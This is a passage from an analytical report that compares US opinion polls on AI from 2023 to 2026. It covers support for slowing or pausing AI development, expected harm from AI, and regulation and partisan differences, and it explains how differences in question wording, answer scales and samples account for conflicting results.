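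Pollsters sometimes ask about the pace of AI development without asking whether people object to it. In a Quinnipiac University Poll in March 2026, 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but some of them may have welcomed the faster pace.

### Support for slowing down

People who think AI is moving too fast presumably want it to slow down, but few polls measure this directly. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from an advocacy group that favours strict regulation, lists several that do. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. In an August 2023 YouGov poll for another advocacy group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 72% of voters preferred slowing it down.

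In the Ipsos poll, 76% also agreed that people need to keep up with AI's advance. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% agreed with both statements. The two views may be consistent, since a person who has to keep up with a technology has a good reason to want it to move more slowly. But some people may have agreed with any statement Ipsos gave them, so the 66% could be too high.

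Polls that ask people to choose between caution and speed avoid this problem but create another. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks to the country, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred a rapid advance (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025).

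Nearly everyone wants companies to get AI right, and neither poll offered the present pace as an option, so a respondent happy with that pace could choose the careful answer. These results are better evidence that Americans reject haste as a goal than that 8 in 10 want development slower than it is now. Gallup's choice between safety rules and speed has the same limitation. The Fox News result still suggests that mentioning China does not by itself make most voters choose speed.

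AP-NORC's poll had similar results. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation and slightly fewer about competing with China. But Americans have little confidence in the politicians who would have to act on these priorities. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

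### Pausing or stopping

Neither YouGov nor Rethink Priorities appears to have repeated the six-month question since April 2023, so it is unknown whether support for that proposal has risen or fallen. Rethink Priorities has since run a larger series of surveys called Pulse. The wave of February to April 2025 reported no pause result, but about 2,800 Americans rated several statements about AI from −3 (disagreement) to +3 (agreement). On average, they agreed that AI poses significant danger (1.2) and only slightly disagreed that AI development should accelerate to gain its benefits, instead of focusing on the risks (−0.3). Even so, 56% in the same wave worried about AI only a little or not at all.

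The closest thing to a newer pause question comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), the advocacy group that published the 2023 letter. In its October 2025 survey, 64% of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. That falls within YouGov's range of 57% to 69%, but the proposal is different. This pause has no end date and could last for decades, which should make it harder to support. However, the phrase "until safety is proven" gives respondents a reason to say yes, since opposing the pause can sound like accepting unsafe AI. These effects may have offset each other, so the similar figures are not evidence that opinion stayed the same.

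In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both this and an immediate pause. The two answers are consistent if people want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but some may have treated both as ways of asking for more caution.

A CBS News poll in September 2026 found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This does not contradict the Future of Life Institute's result. Some people may accept a temporary pause but reject a permanent halt, and some who support a pause when it is the only option may prefer a slowdown when they can choose one.

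## Expected harm from AI and support for regulation

Pollsters have tracked Americans' general view of AI for longer than they have asked about a pause. Pew, Gallup and YouGov each repeat a question on it, but their trends differ. Pew's results have been flat since 2023, Gallup's fell and then recovered, and YouGov's rose steeply in the first half of 2025.

### Three trackers

Pew asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, and its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists every result since 2021. In an annual survey with Bentley University, Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. YouGov asks whether "the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society" will be positive, negative or neither.

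| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Bentley-Gallup: more harm than good | YouGov: negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | – |
| 2024 | 51% | 31% | 34% (December) |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 40% (March), 41% (April), 47% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | 46% (April) |

Survey dates explain one difference between the polls. Pew's only large change came between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and summer 2023. Bentley-Gallup (2023) surveyed 5,458 adults in May 2023, when much of the shift had probably already happened, and YouGov's series starts later. Pew's 2021 survey also described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. Dropping that description the next year changed the result by only one point.

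Pew also asks about a feeling, while Gallup and YouGov ask about an outcome. A person can be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to do as much good as harm. In 2026, 52% of adults in Pew's poll were more concerned than excited and 39% in Gallup's saw more harm than good, so at least 13% of adults were probably in that position. If some of these people came to expect more harm than good, Gallup's figure would rise without any change in Pew's. Such a shift could account for all of Gallup's 8-point rise from 2025 to 2026.

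The middle options differ too. In 2026, 52% chose the middle option in Gallup's poll and 37% did in Pew's, but only 17% told YouGov that the effects would be neither positive nor negative. YouGov also offers "somewhat negative", which takes less conviction to choose than "more harm than good". Small shifts in opinion should therefore show up sooner in YouGov's figures, which may explain why YouGov's figures rose in early 2025 while Gallup's stayed at 31%.

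Gallup and YouGov both found that fewer Americans had negative expectations of AI in 2024 than do now. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,152 adults, also reports less optimism than a year earlier about AI's effect on the economy, productivity and jobs. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that a growing number of Americans think AI does more harm than good in their daily lives and in education.

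Young adults account for a large part of the change. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who see more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those 50 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). YouGov found no such gap in April, with 44% of both its youngest and its oldest group expecting negative effects. But YouGov's age groups are small, and opt-in panels are least reliable for young adults, so the Gallup and Pew results deserve more weight.

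### Expected harm in 2026

Five pollsters measured expected or perceived harm in 2026. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 citizens about AI's impact on the country over the next 10 years, while Pew asked about the next 20. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) covers AI's impact on society today.

| Poll, 2026 | Positive or more good | Negative or more harm | Middle answer or unsure | Negative, among those who took a side |
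|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | 31% | 46% | 25% | 60% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), February | 16% | 40% | 44% | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 17% | 42% | 41% | 71% |
| Ipsos | 10% | 35% | 55% | 78% |
| Gallup (Bentley) | 9% | 39% | 52% | 81% |

The negative share varies by 11 points across these polls and the positive share by 22, even though the positive share is much smaller. Pollsters seem to agree fairly well on how many Americans expect harm, but the number who expect good depends heavily on the other answers offered. Pew's middle answer, "equally positive and negative", fits people who expect both large benefits and large harms. YouGov's "neither positive nor negative" doesn't fit them, so some may have picked "somewhat positive" instead.

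Many Americans hold mixed views of AI. In Annenberg's survey, 57% expected AI to benefit medical research, more than three times the share who expected it to benefit the country as a whole.

Ipsos compared its American results with the Ipsos AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in 2026. Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, and they were more pessimistic than most about its effects on disinformation and jobs. People in Canada, Australia and Great Britain were also more nervous and less excited about AI than people in other countries.

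### Monmouth's 9% and Rethink Priorities' 48%

The largest conflict among these polls dates from early 2023. In January, 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% expected more harm than good, and 46% expected equal amounts. In April, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% expected more good, 31% expected more harm, and 19% expected equal amounts. It called this its biggest departure from earlier polls and said the cause was unclear.

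Timing does not explain the difference between Rethink Priorities' result and Monmouth's. Tech.co's *Survey* reported that in Bentley-Gallup's May 2023 survey, a few weeks after Rethink Priorities', 10% expected AI to do more good than harm, 40% expected more harm than good, and 50% expected equal amounts. Those figures nearly match Monmouth's. If timing were the explanation, opinion would have had to swing by nearly 40 points and back within four months.

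Bentley-Gallup's result is also evidence that Monmouth's small telephone sample does not explain its finding, since Gallup used an online probability panel of more than 5,000 people. Gallup (2024) found that 13% chose "more good than harm", and the share was 9% in 2026. It was 11% in Monmouth's 2015 poll. About one in ten Americans picks this answer when given these three choices.

The answer scale is a better explanation. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so. With Monmouth's three answers, many of them would probably choose "equal amounts". This explains the conflict only if most people in Monmouth's middle group leaned towards good.

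Two comparisons suggest that more than half of them do. Monmouth also asked the same sample whether machines able to think for themselves would help or hurt people's quality of life, with no middle option. 34% answered "help" and 56% "hurt". The positive share was 25 points higher than on the first question, and the negative share was 15 points higher.

Gallup's surveys show the same thing. In Bentley-Gallup (2025), 31% said AI did more harm than good and 57% said it did equal amounts of each, which leaves about 12% for more good. In June 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between two statements, and Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025) reports that 49% chose each. The first described AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use to improve their lives. The second described it as very different from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society. Someone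 could accept the first statement without expecting much good from AI, so the even split probably overstates how far people who see equal harm and good lean towards AI.

But the scale can't explain the whole gap. Rethink Priorities' middle group was 27 points smaller than Monmouth's. Even if all 27 points had gone to "more good", Monmouth's share for that answer would have reached only 36%, well short of Rethink Priorities' 48%. The share expecting more harm was also 10 points lower in Rethink Priorities' poll. Extra answer options give people little reason to leave the "more harm" side, because those who chose it in Monmouth's poll had already turned down "equal amounts".

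Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description of AI may have frightened people. Monmouth told respondents that AI is sometimes described as "computers being able to think for themselves". It then asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to develop" such computers, wording that comes from a 1987 poll and treats AI as hypothetical. Such wording could well bring hostile robots to mind. However, Bentley-Gallup got nearly the same result in May 2023 when it asked about the harm and good that AI does now, so the description probably had little effect, if any.

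The remaining possible explanation for Rethink Priorities' more positive result is its use of a Prolific sample. People who use AI are far more positive about it than others. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of those who used AI tools at least weekly expected a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, close to Rethink Priorities' 48% and 31%. Weekly users made up 32% of the public, which implies figures of about 14% and 56% among everyone else. Rethink Priorities did not adjust for AI use, so its estimate would be too positive if Prolific's members used AI more than other people did in 2023.

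The scale and the sample together could plausibly explain the whole gap, with the scale contributing more. Stevens Institute of Technology (2023) falls between the two polls, with 38% saying the positives of AI in everyday life outweighed the negatives, down from 48% in 2021. So Monmouth's 9% includes only the Americans who see net benefits in AI clearly enough to choose that answer over "equal amounts".

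### A federal agency for AI

Rethink Priorities' respondents expected more good from AI than Monmouth's but were more supportive of regulating it. Both pollsters asked about a federal agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices before companies can sell them. In Monmouth's poll, 55% were in favour and 41% against. Rethink Priorities estimated 70% in favour, 21% against and 9% unsure.

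This makes the sample a weaker explanation. In Rethink Priorities' data, people who expected more good than harm were more likely to oppose the agency, so a sample of AI enthusiasts should have produced less support than Monmouth's, not more. The effect may be small, though. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 63% of heavy AI users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users.

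Undecided respondents don't explain the gap either. Among those with an opinion, support was 57% in the Monmouth poll and 77% in the Rethink Priorities poll, so excluding the undecided widens the gap from 15 points to 20.

Support for the agency in Monmouth's poll varied by party and age. It was 70% among Democrats, 56% among independents and 36% among Republicans, so a sample would have to consist entirely of Democrats to reach 70% on party alone. Support was 76% among adults under 35 and just under half among older adults, so about four in five respondents would have to be under 35 to reach 70% on age alone. Rethink Priorities adjusted for party and age, but its estimate could still be too high if older people on Prolific have views closer to those of young people than other older people do.

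The questions were very similar but differed in form. Monmouth asked whether people would "favor or oppose" having an agency, which draws attention to the new body. Rethink Priorities asked a yes/no question about whether such an agency should regulate AI. Some people may have said yes because they wanted AI regulated and cared little about who did it. Yes/no questions also encourage people to agree.

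Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Monmouth's respondents had just judged six uses of AI, including armed drones, robotic nurses and safety systems at nuclear plants. Most disliked four of the six, which should have made regulation more attractive. If Rethink Priorities asked its questions in the order it reports them, its respondents had just read about technology leaders calling for a pause.

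That letter did not exist in January. Support for an agency, unlike opinion on whether AI does good or harm, could have changed between the polls, because there was a public debate about controlling AI in spring 2023. Neither pollster appears to have repeated the question, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point difference came from the date and how much from the wording. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, even with Monmouth's wide margin of error.

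### General wishes, named regulators and trade-offs

Support is usually higher when a question names no regulator. Rethink Priorities cites a November 2022 Harris-MITRE poll of 2,050 adults, in which 82% supported government regulation of AI. Two months later, 55% of respondents in a Monmouth poll supported an FDA-style agency for AI.

In a YouGov poll from April 2026, 48% of respondents said AI should be regulated much more and 27% said somewhat more. Only 4% wanted less regulation, while 9% wanted no change and 11% were not sure. Few people can know what rules already apply to AI, so the combined 75% is best taken as a general preference for more regulation. It does not show how strict people want the rules to be.

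A June 2025 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos found weaker support for regulation. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2025) reports that a plurality, but not a majority, wanted greater regulation. The survey covered quantum computing as well as AI, and many Americans have no settled view on either.

Pew has also asked whether people worry more that the government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that both Democrats and Republicans worried more about too little regulation of chatbots. A person can give that answer without supporting any particular law.

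Gallup's 2025 survey with SCSP is especially useful because Gallup asked the same people several kinds of question. Vigers and Lall report that 97% thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When Gallup asked who should write the rules for companies, 54% chose the US government and 53% chose companies working together, so some people chose both. Only 16% would let each company write its own. The 54% is almost the same as support for the agency Monmouth asked about, although people who did not choose the government in Gallup's survey were not necessarily against government rules.

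The survey also included a trade-off between rules and speed. Among respondents, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that means developing AI more slowly. Another 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure.

Gallup's safety and data rules were more popular than Monmouth's federal agency, even though Gallup said the rules could slow AI development and Monmouth mentioned no drawback. This is probably because rejecting Monmouth's agency only meant turning down a new federal body, while rejecting Gallup's first option meant accepting weaker rules in return for speed. The word "maintain" also makes the rules sound like something the country already has, and Gallup didn't say which rules it meant. Support for the rules doesn't imply indifference to competition, since 79% of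 the same respondents thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Many Americans may want rules but doubt the people who would enforce them. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted the companies to. Only 27% told Gallup in 2026 that they trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly.

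### Party differences

Republicans and Democrats are about equally uneasy about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in a June 2025 Pew survey. The gap between the parties on regulation ranges from 6 to 34 points, depending on the question.

| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
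|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2026: AI should be more regulated | 83% | 70% | 77% | 6 points |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025: keep safety rules even if development slows | 88% | 79% | 79% | 9 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 61% | 58% | 22 points |
| YouGov, April 2026: oppose federal government blocking state AI laws | 50% | 40% | 28% | 22 points |
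| Monmouth University, January 2023: favour an FDA-style agency | 70% | 56% | 36% | 34 points |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats is smallest on questions about rules in general and larger on questions about what the government should do or has done. In a single YouGov sample, Republicans were nearly as likely as Democrats to want more regulation, but 43% of Republicans supported letting the federal government block state AI laws, compared with 21% of Democrats. Thirty percent of all respondents were unsure about blocking state laws, compared with 11% on regulation in general.

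Annenberg asked people to judge the government, so their answers partly reflect what they think of the Trump administration. Even so, most Republicans said the government had done too little. Their share rose from 53% in February and March to 58% in the summer, though the change could be due to chance. The figure for independents is less certain because Annenberg's summary of its first survey gives 72%, while its later table gives 61% for the same survey, based on only about 160 people.

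In Pew's polls, confidence in government regulation of AI appears to change with the party in power. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under President Trump, Gottfried and colleagues found that 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Among all adults, the share rose only from 62% to 67%. The question's wording also matters. Anderson and Bishop report that only 47% had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI when the question did not mention the government.

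Monmouth asked about an FDA-style agency when a Democrat was president. If a pollster repeated the question now, the 34-point gap might well be smaller, with Republicans more willing to trust a federal agency and Democrats less so.
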